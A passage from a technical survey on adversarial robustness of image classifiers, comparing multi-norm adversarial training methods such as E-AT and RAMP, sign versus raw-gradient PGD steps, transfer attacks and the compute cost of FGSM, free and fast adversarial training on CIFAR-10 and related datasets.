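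Real photographs are much more complicated than this setting, and the conflict is milder in experiments. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 2000/255, about 7.8. Networks trained for a single norm reached 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity and 66.2% under L1. If one network matched both figures, and its failures under the two attacks overlapped as much as possible, its union accuracy would be 66.2%. The best network they trained for both norms reached 61.1%. Their multi-norm networks had 100% accuracy on the training images, so the drop in accuracy appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspected that the networks had memorised the training images because they had failed to learn features that resist both attacks.

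Handwritten digits were harder than photographs. A network trained against L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together had a union accuracy of only about 50%, partly because of gradient masking. Its first layer had learned to discard pixel values below a threshold, which stops L-infinity attacks because most pixels in these images are black and the attack can't raise them past the threshold. An L1 or L2 attack can raise a few of them past it, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so a gradient-based search doesn't find these perturbations. The network therefore appeared robust to L1 and L2 attacks when tested with PGD, but gradient-free attacks broke it. Training led to the masking because it lowered the loss on the perturbations that PGD could find.

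### Averaging the losses or taking the worst

The two simplest methods, both from Tramèr and Boneh, run a separate attack under each norm. If $\delta_p$ is the perturbation that the attack under norm p finds, the training loss for an image is one of

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{p} L(\theta, x+\delta_p, y) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_{p} L(\theta, x+\delta_p, y)$$

Suppose the three attacks on an image give losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 2.4. Averaging gives a loss of 1.07, and the update uses all three perturbed images, including two that the network already handles well. Taking the worst uses only the image with a loss of 2.4. This targets union accuracy directly, but it computes all three attacks and discards two. Both methods take about three times as long as training for one norm.

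### Combining the norms inside each attack step

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that three separate attacks each search only their own region. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds a single perturbation and reconsiders the norm at every step:

1. Compute the input gradient at the current perturbation.
2. Form three candidate steps from it: a sign step for L-infinity, a step along the gradient itself for L2, and a step that changes only the coordinates with the largest gradients for L1.
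3. Add each candidate to the current perturbation and project the result onto the allowed set for that norm.
4. Run the network on the three results and keep the one with the highest loss.

The perturbation can begin with sign steps and finish with an L1 step, but it always ends inside one of the three allowed sets. The candidates share a gradient, so each step needs three forward passes but only one backward pass. Training takes about twice as long as for a single norm.

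Maini and colleagues reported that multi steepest descent reached a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for averaging and 34.9% for taking the worst. On handwritten digits, the figures were 58.4%, 34.9% and 42.1%, respectively. They used a broad set of attacks but not AutoAttack. When Croce and Hein trained all the methods themselves on CIFAR-10, multi steepest descent no longer beat taking the worst, with 43.9% against 44.0%.

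Tuning may explain much of the difference. In Maini and colleagues' search over training settings for handwritten digits, taking the worst perturbation exceeded 40% union accuracy in only one in ten configurations, while multi steepest descent exceeded 50% in about four in ten. The practical advantage of multi steepest descent may be that it works without extensive tuning.

### Training on one norm at a time

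An approach that takes less compute is to pick one norm at random for each batch of images and run only that attack. Stochastic adversarial training, an existing method that Croce and Hein tested, samples from L1, L2 and L-infinity. Their own method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), samples from only L1 and L-infinity.

The argument for leaving out L2 is exact for a linear classifier. Let $w_i$ be its weights and m the amount by which its score must fall before the label changes. An L-infinity attacker can lower the score by $\varepsilon_\infty \sum_i |w_i|$, and an L1 attacker, who puts everything on the most heavily weighted coordinate, can lower it by $\varepsilon_1 \max_i |w_i|$. If the classifier withstands both, m exceeds both amounts, so

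$$m^2 > \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty \,\max_i|w_i|\,\sum_i|w_i| \;\ge\; \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty \sum_i w_i^2$$

An L2 attacker with radius r can lower the score by $r\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, so the classifier also withstands every L2 attack with a radius up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$. With the usual radii of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L∞, this bound is just over 0.6, which is larger than the usual L2 radius of 0.5.

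Croce and Hein conjectured that the rule extends to neural networks, which are not linear. In support, they trained networks with pairs of L-infinity and L1 radii that all have the same product, from 16/255 with 6 to 4/255 with 24. The networks had almost the same L2 robustness. The rule also indicates where E-AT should fail. In later experiments that raised the L2 radius to 1.5, well beyond 0.6, E-AT had a union accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for taking the worst of all three norms.

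For short training runs, Croce and Hein's method, E-AT, chooses between the L1 and L-infinity norms in proportion to the network's current error rate under each. If the network fails on 90% of images under L1 and 60% under L-infinity, E-AT uses L1 for 90/(90 + 60), or 60%, of the batches.

### RAMP

The most elaborate of these methods, *RAMP*, is motivated by forgetting. Jiang and Singh (2024) found that a network trained for L-infinity lost much of its L-infinity robustness within one pass over the data when they trained it further on L1 perturbations. RAMP attacks each image under the two norms that conflict most, L-infinity and L1 at the usual radii, and trains on the worse of the two results. For images that the network still classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack, it also adds a penalty that grows as the predictions for the L1 version move away from those for the L-infinity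 version.

RAMP also includes a step meant to recover clean accuracy. In each epoch, it computes how ordinary training and adversarial training would each change the parameters. For each layer, it keeps part of the ordinary change if the two changes point in broadly the same direction, and drops it otherwise. The update then gives equal weight to what remains and to the adversarial change.

### Union accuracy and cost

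The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, with a small residual network trained from scratch in each case. The figures for the first five rows come from Croce and Hein, and those for RAMP come from Jiang and Singh. Training time is relative to adversarial training for a single norm.

| Method | Attacks on each image | Clean | L-infinity | Union | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
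| Average | all three norms | 84.6% | 40.8% | 40.1% | 3.2 |
| Worst | all three norms | 80.4% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| Multi steepest descent | one, combining the norms | 81.1% | 44.9% | 43.9% | 2.0 |
| Random choice of norm | one of the three | 83.9% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 1.1 |
| E-AT | L-infinity or L1 | 81.9% | 43.0% | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| RAMP | L-infinity and L1 | 81.2% | 46.0% | 44.6% | 2.0 |

RAMP's union accuracy is 0.6 points higher than that of training on the worst perturbation, but repeated runs vary by at least that much, so its clearer advantage is shorter training time. E-AT's union accuracy is about two points lower, but it takes hardly longer than training for one norm. In every row, union accuracy is within two points of L-infinity accuracy, so nearly every image classified correctly under the L-infinity attack is also classified correctly under the other two. L-infinity accuracy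 therefore limits union accuracy at these radii, and a network trained for L-infinity alone reaches only 48.1% L-infinity accuracy.

Which norm limits union accuracy depends on the radii. When Jiang and Singh lowered the L-infinity radius to 2/255, union accuracy equalled L1 accuracy for every method they tried, at 59.1% for RAMP. When they raised it to 16/255, RAMP's union accuracy was 25.0%, close to its L-infinity accuracy of 25.7%.

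### Adapting a network that is already robust

Training from scratch isn't always necessary. Croce and Hein took the small network trained for L-infinity and trained it for three more epochs with each method. Its union accuracy, 7.7% at the start of this experiment, rose to 42.2% with both E-AT and taking the worst, and to 42.6% with multi steepest descent. These results are close to those of training from scratch. With E-AT, the network's L-infinity accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. Starting from an ordinarily trained network gave uncompetitive robustness and low clean accuracy.

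Because the extra training is so short, the method also suits networks that would take a lot of compute to retrain. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union accuracy of a large CIFAR-10 network from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its L-infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. One epoch on ImageNet raised a vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%. In Jiang and Singh's own comparison, which used all the test images, RAMP reached 53.3% on the large CIFAR-10 network and 29.1% on the transformer, compared with 51.6% and 23.4% for E-AT.

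Brief training can also shift a network's robustness from one norm to another. After three epochs of L2 training, the same large network had an L2 accuracy of 80.0%, close to the 81.7% of a network trained for L2 from the start. Its accuracy under L-infinity, the original norm, fell to 47.4%. After three epochs of L1 training instead, it had an L1 accuracy of 70.2%, and its L-infinity accuracy fell to 33.9%.

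### Attacks that mix norms

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks one norm for each image. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who splits the budget, for example by using half the L-infinity radius and half the L1 radius on the same image. Splitting doesn't help against a linear classifier, because the change in the score is a weighted average of the changes the two full attacks could achieve, so it can't exceed the larger one. Their CIFAR-10 network behaved roughly this way, with accuracy falling from 61.1% to 58.0%. Splitting the budget between L-infinity noise and a small rotation or shift reduced accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits.

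In *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) mixed the norms within a single image. At each step, their attack computes the same three candidate steps as multi steepest descent but selects among them separately for each coordinate. Trying every combination is infeasible, so the attack gives each coordinate weights over the three candidates, adjusts the weights by gradient ascent on the loss, and keeps the candidate with the largest weight. A CIFAR-10 network trained with multi steepest descent had 44.1% accuracy under L-infinity AutoAttack, the strongest single-norm attack in their test, and 26.0% under the mixed attack. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 22.2% and 14.0%.

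This drop of 18 points does not mean that the training failed, because the attack allows perturbations far outside those the network trained on. After each step, the attack projects the coordinates assigned to each norm using that norm's full budget, so the budgets add up. On a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could move 3,060 coordinates by 0.03 each and the other 12 from 0 to 1. The whole perturbation would have an L1 length of about 104, against a limit of 12, and a largest change of 1, against a limit of 0.03. Tran and colleagues justify the larger set of perturbations by measures of visual similarity, on which their images score about as well as those from ordinary L-infinity attacks.

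The attack also misses many harmful perturbations in the set it searches. Against three networks trained only for L-infinity, accuracy was about 21% under the mixed attack but between 7% and 11% under L1 AutoAttack. The mixed attack can assign every coordinate to L1, so a perfect search would have lowered accuracy at least as much as the L1 attack did.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Progress since 2019 has been slow on the small CIFAR-10 network that most of these studies use. Taking the worst, one of the original methods, gives 44.0% union accuracy and RAMP gives 44.6%, while 48.1% would be possible if training for the other norms did not reduce L-infinity robustness. The gap is wider for large networks. RAMP reached 53.3% with a network that had 65.6% accuracy under L-infinity before the extra training, and the best single-norm result has since risen to 73.71%. Some of this gap may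 come from stopping after three epochs, since Croce and Hein found that union accuracy kept improving with longer training.

Work from 2026 reports gains over earlier multi-norm methods. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a network with several specialised parts, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each input. Its union accuracy is 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for multi steepest descent, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet), compared with 35.84%. *S2O* (2026) adds a term based on weight statistics to RAMP and reports the best union accuracy at two sets of radii, one with a smaller L-infinity radius than usual and one with a larger L2 radius. Both papers compare their methods with other multi-norm methods, so the results don't establish that the gap to single-norm training has closed. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision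 Transformers* (2026) still finds lower robust accuracy under multi-norm attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, though more training data reduces the error.

### When one norm is enough

Training for one norm is certainly enough when its allowed set contains the others. For L-infinity at 8/255 and L1 on CIFAR-10, one set contains the other only if the L1 radius is at least 96.4 or at most 8/255. The usual L1 radius is 12, so neither set contains the other.

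Some pairs of norms probably don't need multi-norm training, even though neither perturbation set contains the other. Training for L1 alone gives 59.5% robust accuracy under L1 and 64.9% under L2, while no multi-norm method in the table exceeds 54.0% under L1. Training for L-infinity alone gives 48.1% under L-infinity and 59.7% under L2, while the multi-norm methods reach at most 46.0% under L-infinity. These comparisons assume that most images classified correctly under the harder attack are also classified correctly under the easier one, as is true for the multi-norm networks.

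Training for several norms is worthwhile when an attacker might use either L-infinity or L1, or when the form of the attack is unknown. Croce and Hein tested larger networks against eight attacks that none of them had trained on, including patches, artificial fog and elastic distortion. The share of images classified correctly under all eight attacks was 2.0% after L-infinity training, 4.5% after L2 training, 8.6% after L1 training and 15.9% after E-AT. On ordinary image corruptions, which involve no attacker, the L2 network was more accurate than the E-AT network, at 79.2% compared with 71.3%.

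## Computing the perturbation: sign steps and their alternatives

A norm and a radius define the allowed perturbations, and the step rule determines which of them the network trains on. Multi steepest descent uses the same calculation to get its three candidate steps, one for each norm.

### The best single step under each norm

For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each coordinate's change times its derivative:

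$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here g is the input gradient. The right-hand side is the linearised loss, and the best single step is the allowed perturbation that maximises it.

L-infinity limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can maximise the linearised loss one coordinate at a time. Each coordinate contributes most when it moves the full distance ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. Moving every coordinate this way gives the sign step, which raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives.

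Under L2, the sum equals the length of the gradient g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The attacker can't change g, so the best perturbation has the full length ε and points in the same direction as g.

Under L1, moving any coordinate by one unit uses one unit of the budget and raises the loss by the absolute value of that coordinate's derivative. The whole budget therefore goes to the coordinate whose derivative is largest in absolute value. On real images, pixel values have a limited range, so the attacker has to spread a large budget over several coordinates.

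Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived a single formula that covers these cases. It applies to any norm of the form $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$ with p above 1, and reaches L1 and L-infinity as limits:

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

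The norm with exponent q is called the dual of the norm with exponent p. Substituting the step into the linearised loss gives the rise:

$$\sum_i g_i\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{\sum_i |g_i|^q}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q$$

Hölder's inequality implies that no allowed perturbation can do better, so the loss rises by the radius times the dual norm of the gradient.

| Limit on the perturbation | Best single step | Rise in the linearised loss |
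|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (q = 1) | every coordinate moves by ε | ε × sum of absolute derivatives |
| L2 (q = 2) | length ε, along the gradient | ε × Euclidean length of the gradient |
| L1 (q infinite) | only the coordinate with the largest derivative moves | ε × largest absolute derivative |

Lyu and colleagues concluded from this that, to a first approximation, training on the best single step adds a penalty to the ordinary loss equal to the radius times the dual norm of the gradient. L-infinity training therefore penalises the sum of all the absolute derivatives, while L1 training penalises only the largest. They considered the L-infinity penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions alike, and they mainly tested L2. Their objection concerns the choice of norm and doesn't affect which step is best once the norm is L-infinity.

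### The same gradient under four norms

Suppose an input has four coordinates, its gradient is (0.8, 0.1, −0.05, 0.05), and no coordinate may move by more than 0.1. The sign step moves each coordinate by 0.1, so it has a Euclidean length of 0.2 and a total change of 0.4. The table compares it with the gradient scaled to the same limit, and with the best steps of equal size under three other norms.

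| Step | Perturbation | Rise in loss | Within 0.1 per coordinate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.100 | yes |
| Gradient scaled to fit | (0.1, 0.013, −0.006, 0.006) | 0.082 | yes |
| Best step for p = 4 | (0.138, 0.069, −0.055, 0.055) | 0.123 | no |
| L2 step of length 0.2 | (0.198, 0.025, −0.012, 0.012) | 0.162 | no |
| L1 step with total change 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.320 | no |

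The last three steps raise the loss more because they move the first coordinate beyond its limit. Shrinking the L2 step until it fits gives the scaled gradient in the second row, which raises the loss by 0.082. The two permitted steps, the sign step and the scaled gradient, each gain 0.080 from the first coordinate. The other three coordinates add 0.020 for the sign step and 0.002 for the scaled gradient.

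The sign step moves the three coordinates that hardly matter as far as the first, which does matter. Moving them less would lose their contribution without letting the first move further, because under an L-infinity limit the allowance left unused on one pixel can't go to another. Moving the first coordinate further would require a different threat model, such as an L2 limit or a budget map with unequal limits.

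### The angle between the gradient and the sign step

How far the sign step points away from the gradient depends on how many coordinates carry most of the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari measure this with the participation ratio, which they adapted from a physicists' measure of how widely an electron is spread out:

$$\mathrm{PR}(g) = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\|g\|_2\,\sqrt d} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}(g)}{d}}$$

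Here θ is the angle between the gradient and its sign vector. If k coordinates have derivatives of equal magnitude and the rest have derivatives of zero, the participation ratio is k. The ratio therefore ranges from 1, when only one coordinate has a nonzero derivative, to d, when all d derivatives are equal in magnitude.

In the example, the sum of the absolute derivatives is 1 and the sum of their squares is 0.655. The participation ratio is 1/0.655, or about 1.53, so the gradient is almost as concentrated as if only one coordinate mattered. The cosine is about 0.62, an angle of 52°. It is also the ratio of the sign step's rise, 0.100, to the rise from an L2 step of equal length, 0.162.

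Angles this large are normal. If the loss derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image followed a bell curve centred on zero, the participation ratio would be about 64% of the 3,072 coordinates and the angle would be 37°. With a participation ratio of 31, about 1% of the coordinates, the angle would be 84°. Mehouachi and Jabari link a falling participation ratio to the sudden collapse of single-step training and use the ratio to choose p.

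### Objections to the sign step

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, treat the angle between the sign step and the direction in which the loss rises fastest as a defect. They calculate that this angle is 33.7° for derivatives of 0.5 and 0.1. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, add that a sign step in two dimensions has only eight possible directions, four along the diagonals and four along the axes. It follows an axis only when one derivative is exactly zero.

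For one step on a nearly linear loss, this objection is weak, because the gradient is the steepest direction among steps of equal Euclidean length, and an L-infinity constraint doesn't limit Euclidean length. Repeated sign steps can also end away from the corners of the allowed set, as *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) points out.

A second objection is that the sign step jumps when a derivative close to zero changes sign. If the third derivative in the example changes from −0.05 to 0.001, the third coordinate of the sign step goes from −0.1 to 0.1. Mehouachi and Jabari note that the best step has no such jump when p is finite, because the movement shrinks to zero along with the derivative. At p = 4, the third coordinate of the step would be about 0.015 after the change. But this protection weakens quickly as p grows. At p = 32, a coordinate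 whose derivative is a thousandth of the gradient's dual norm still moves by 80% of the radius.

On the linearised loss, the jump has little effect, since a derivative of 0.001 contributes only 0.0001 over the full distance. When the loss is curved, however, the jump can overshoot. Suppose moving a coordinate by δ changes the loss by 0.05δ − 0.5δ². The derivative at the start is 0.05, so a sign step moves the coordinate by the full 0.1, where the gain is zero. Stopping halfway would have gained 0.00125. Wang, Cornelius and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Few-step Adversarial Training from a Frequency Perspective*, argue similarly for steps proportional to the gradient, on the grounds that a small derivative is more likely to change sign along the way, so its coordinate should move less.

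The third objection, that the sign discards the relative sizes of the derivatives, matters most over several small steps. Cheng and colleagues point out that the first few steps usually don't reach the limits. Until they do, a step along the gradient gains more than a sign step of the same Euclidean length. The table compares the two kinds of step on the four-coordinate example, starting from the unperturbed input and keeping the gradient constant. Each sign step moves every coordinate by 0.01, which gives it a length of 0.02, and each gradient step has the same length.

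| Steps taken | Rise with sign steps | Rise with gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| 8 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| 9 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.084 |

The gradient steps bring the first coordinate to its limit at the sixth step and gain very little after that. The sign steps overtake them at the ninth. However, a single sign step of 0.1 would have reached the final value of 0.100, so the gradient steps lead early only because the sign steps are small.

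### How large each step should be

A sign attack with T steps of size α can move a coordinate by at most αT. A random start may put a coordinate at the opposite end of its range from where the attack pushes it, a distance of 2ε, so αT should be at least 2ε. At a radius of 8/255 that distance is 16/255, slightly more than the 14/255 covered by Mądry and colleagues' seven steps of 2/255. If the signs of the derivatives never changed, 87.5% of the coordinates would reach their limits in seven steps of this size, compared with 62.5% in five steps and all of them in ten.

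Very large steps have the opposite problem. In the curved example above, the loss peaks at 0.05. Sign steps of 0.1 alternate between 0 and 0.1 and gain nothing at either point, while steps of 0.02 end up alternating between 0.04 and 0.06, where the gain is 96% of the best possible.

Wang and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 network with sign steps of 2/255 and 8/255. After one step, the network's robust accuracy was 80.0% with the small step size and 62.7% with the large one. After 20 steps, accuracy was 45.9% with both, although the small steps produced a higher average loss (3.24 compared with 3.13). Large steps suit a short attack, but a long attack benefits from smaller steps near the end. Auto-PGD shrinks its steps for this reason.

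A step proportional to the raw gradient has no natural scale. Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, note that most derivatives for handwritten digits lie between 0.00001 and 0.0001, far smaller than the difference between neighbouring pixel values. Wang and colleagues searched multipliers from 10,000 to 1,000,000,000 and chose 75,000,000. With pixel values from 0 to 255, if a coordinate's derivative exceeds about one ten-millionth, that multiplier moves the coordinate by at least the full radius of 8. Clipping then leaves the coordinate at its limit, as it would after a large sign step.

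The four-coordinate example shows the same convergence. Adding the whole gradient to the input and clipping gives (0.1, 0.1, −0.05, 0.05), which raises the loss by 0.095. Adding twice the gradient and clipping gives exactly the sign step. An "unsigned" attack with a large multiplier is therefore close to a sign attack, except that coordinates with very small derivatives move less.

The right multiplier also changes during training because it depends on the size of the gradients. When a network becomes confident on an image, the gradient for that image is small, so a fixed multiplier produces a smaller step, while a sign step keeps its size. Rescaling each gradient to a fixed length, as Cheng and colleagues do, removes this problem.

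### Attacks on the same network

Sign and gradient steps are nearly equally strong when the attacker has the network's own gradients. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared three attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255. One was ordinary PGD with the sign, and another used the raw gradient and clipped the perturbation after every step.

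Their third attack, raw gradient descent (RGD), also uses the raw gradient, but it keeps an unclipped running total of the steps and clips only the copy that it adds to the image. Suppose a coordinate has a limit of 8 and its first two steps are +12 and −6. With clipping after every step, the perturbation is 8 and then 2. Under RGD, the total is 12 and then 6, so the perturbation is 8 and then 6. The excess from the first step makes the coordinate slower to turn back.

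| Attack | Accuracy after 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | Perturbation entries at the limit after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | 65.5% | 46.7% | 43.8% | 43.2% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped every step | 58.7% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.7% | 45.1% | 43.4% | 42.9% | 70.6% |

Both raw-gradient attacks are clearly stronger after one step, but the sign attack catches up with the clipped version by the third step and comes within 0.3 points of RGD by the seventh. Yang and colleagues tuned each attack's step size, but they started sign PGD from a random point and the other two from the unchanged image. Only 31.7% of the sign attack's coordinates were at their limits after the first step, whereas a full-radius sign step from a random start would put about half there. This suggests that the sign attack was taking smaller steps, which probably explains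 part of its early weakness.

Yang and colleagues attribute the sign's success to how far it moves the perturbation at each step. They support this with a theorem that, for a network with one hidden layer, the gain from a step can't exceed a quantity that grows with the change in the perturbation. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee that a larger movement gains more. In their measurements, RGD puts fewer coordinates at the limit than sign PGD but lowers accuracy slightly more, so putting more coordinates at the limit doesn't always make an attack stronger.

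Across four other robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, seven RGD steps lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.36 percentage points more than seven sign steps did. At 16/255, the difference was 0.3 to 0.8 points. Yang and colleagues also replaced the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with RGD steps, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 points on the eleven networks they tested. These differences could affect a close ranking, but they don't suggest that sign-based evaluation greatly overestimates robust accuracy.

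Liu and Tsang tried a compromise that keeps each gradient entry's sign and some of its relative size. They divide the gradient by its largest entry, multiply by a whole number b, and round to the nearest whole number without letting any entry become zero. With b = 10, the gradient (0.8, 0.1, −0.05, 0.05) becomes (10, 1, −1, 1), and with b = 1 the method reduces to the sign. In a 200-step attack on a robust handwritten-digit network, the lowest accuracy in five runs was 92.56% with signs and 92.17% with b = 200. They report larger gains with fewer steps or a larger radius.

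### Attacks that transfer to other networks

The largest reported gains from dropping the sign come from transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and uses it against another. Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 images from a 2017 attack competition and attacked them with ten steps at a radius of 16/255. They compared the sign with two replacements:

- The first rescales the gradient to the same Euclidean length as the sign vector.
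- The second chooses the scale by ranking the derivatives. On an image with 268,203 coordinates, the coordinate with the 120,000th smallest derivative moves by exactly the ordinary step size. Coordinates with larger derivatives move further, and the rest move less.

With the basic iterative attack, the first replacement raised the average success rate against other ordinarily trained networks by about 10 percentage points and the second by about 19. With an attack that accumulates gradients over successive steps, the first replacement brought no improvement and the second added about 3 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to clipping, since the accumulated gradients were so large that most pixels hit their limits.

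Removing the sign does not by itself make an attack transfer better. When Yang and colleagues transferred ten-step attacks from one ImageNet network to another, DenseNet-121, the success rate at 8/255 was 54.5% with signs, 24.3% with the clipped raw gradient and 59.4% with RGD. The scale of the step and the treatment of clipping mattered more than the sign. In other work on transfer, Yuan and colleagues train small networks to choose a scale multiplier for each image at each step, while *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) replaces the sign with a smooth curve and increases the step size as the attack proceeds.

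These results have little bearing on adversarial training, where the attack always targets the network being trained. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, signed and unsigned attacks both succeeded on nearly every image against the network whose gradients they used, so the improvement was entirely in how well the perturbations transferred to other networks.

### Training with unsigned steps

Two groups trained networks on CIFAR-10 with unsigned steps at a radius of 8/255 and found higher robust accuracy, with the clearest gains at five steps. Wang and colleagues tested their networks with 20 sign steps, and Yang and colleagues used 10.

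| Experiment | Steps in training | Clean accuracy: signed / unsigned | Robust accuracy: signed / unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, wide residual network | 5 | 88.5% / 87.8% | 45.0% / 48.9% |
| Same network | 10 | 87.3% / 87.6% | 47.3% / 49.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, residual network | 5 | 84.4% / 76.4% | 29.3% / 44.7% |
| Same network | 10 | 79.4% / 78.4% | 38.2% / 47.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, wide residual network | 5 | 89.8% / 86.2% | 37.9% / 52.2% |
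| Same network | 10 | 80.5% / 86.0% | 48.3% / 52.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, plain convolutional network | 5 | 86.9% / 82.7% | 26.0% / 42.8% |
| Same network | 10 | 82.1% / 82.6% | 41.4% / 43.0% |

Wang and colleagues designed their attack to change an image's frequencies, then proved that it amounts to PGD without the sign. Training with five unsigned steps gave their network higher robust accuracy than training with ten signed ones (48.9% compared with 47.3%), which would halve the computation needed for the attack. But their signed training used steps of 2/255, and five such steps can move at most 62.5% of randomly started coordinates to their limits. When they attacked Mądry and colleagues' network, its accuracy was 55.5% after five sign steps of 2/255, 46.6% after five of 8/255, and 46.5% after five unsigned steps. Wang and colleagues did not train a network with the larger sign steps,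 which might have closed most of the gap between signed and unsigned training.

They found one difference that step size doesn't obviously explain. When they raised the test radius to 16/255, the network trained with ten sign steps kept 28.9% accuracy under a 20-step sign attack but only 15.2% under an unsigned one. For the network trained with ten unsigned steps, the figures were 18.4% and 15.1%. Twenty steps of 2/255 can cross the whole range at that radius. Sign steps apparently missed perturbations that harmed a network trained on sign steps, so an evaluation should include at least one attack that works differently.

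Yang and colleagues report much larger gains, up to 16.8 points, but over weak signed baselines. Their residual network, trained with ten sign steps, had 38.2% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. The small residual network that Croce and Hein trained for L-infinity reached 48.1% under stronger attacks. The architectures and training settings differ, but a ten-point gap suggests that Yang and colleagues' baseline fell well short of what signed training can achieve. They also tested only with PGD, so gradient masking may explain some of the improvement.

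There is little reason to replace sign steps when training with ten or more attack steps. With five or fewer, unsigned steps are worth trying, but a simpler first change is to increase the size of the sign step to at least 2ε divided by the number of steps. For five steps at a radius of 8/255, that means at least 3.2/255 instead of the usual 2/255.

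## How many steps to take: training cost and sudden collapse

The attack that needs the least compute takes a single step of full radius. Adversarial training with this attack is several times faster than with ten-step PGD, but the network can lose all its robustness within one epoch.

### Counting gradient computations

Most of the compute in training goes to gradient computations, each a forward pass through the network followed by a backward pass. Ordinary training needs one per update. FGSM training needs two, one to perturb the image and one to update the parameters, and PGD training with k steps needs k + 1. The last column applies these counts to 30 epochs over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

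| Training | Gradient computations per update | Total, in millions of images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1.5 |
| FGSM | 2 | 3.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 12.0 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 16.5 |

Measured times match these counts only roughly. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with more than twenty methods. FGSM took 1,996 seconds of GPU time and PGD took 6,954, about 3.5 times as long. Based on the counts, PGD would take that much longer with about six steps, or with more steps if fixed work such as loading images takes up part of each iteration.

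### Free and fast adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training (2019) gets both gradients from the same backward pass. For each batch of images, it works as follows:

1. Add the current perturbation to the images and run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradient for the parameters and for the input.
2. Update the parameters, and move the perturbation by a sign step of full radius, clipped to the limit.
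3. Repeat on the same batch, for example eight times in all, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

With eight repeats, ten passes over the data take as much computation as 80 ordinary epochs. The weakness is that each new batch starts with a perturbation computed for other images.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbation did not start at zero. They returned to FGSM with a random starting point inside the allowed set, and added general speed-ups such as low-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. Their shortest CIFAR-10 run reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with ten hours for the original free training. The table compares longer runs that use the same speed-ups, all at a radius of 8/255 and tested with 50 PGD steps from ten random starts.

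| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unchanged image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, eight repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

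Wong and colleagues concluded that single-step FGSM with a random start was as effective as PGD. That is true when FGSM is compared with Mądry and colleagues' original network, which had 45.8% robust accuracy. PGD with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 points higher than the best FGSM run, but took more than five times as long to train.

### Catastrophic overfitting and how it shows in the logs

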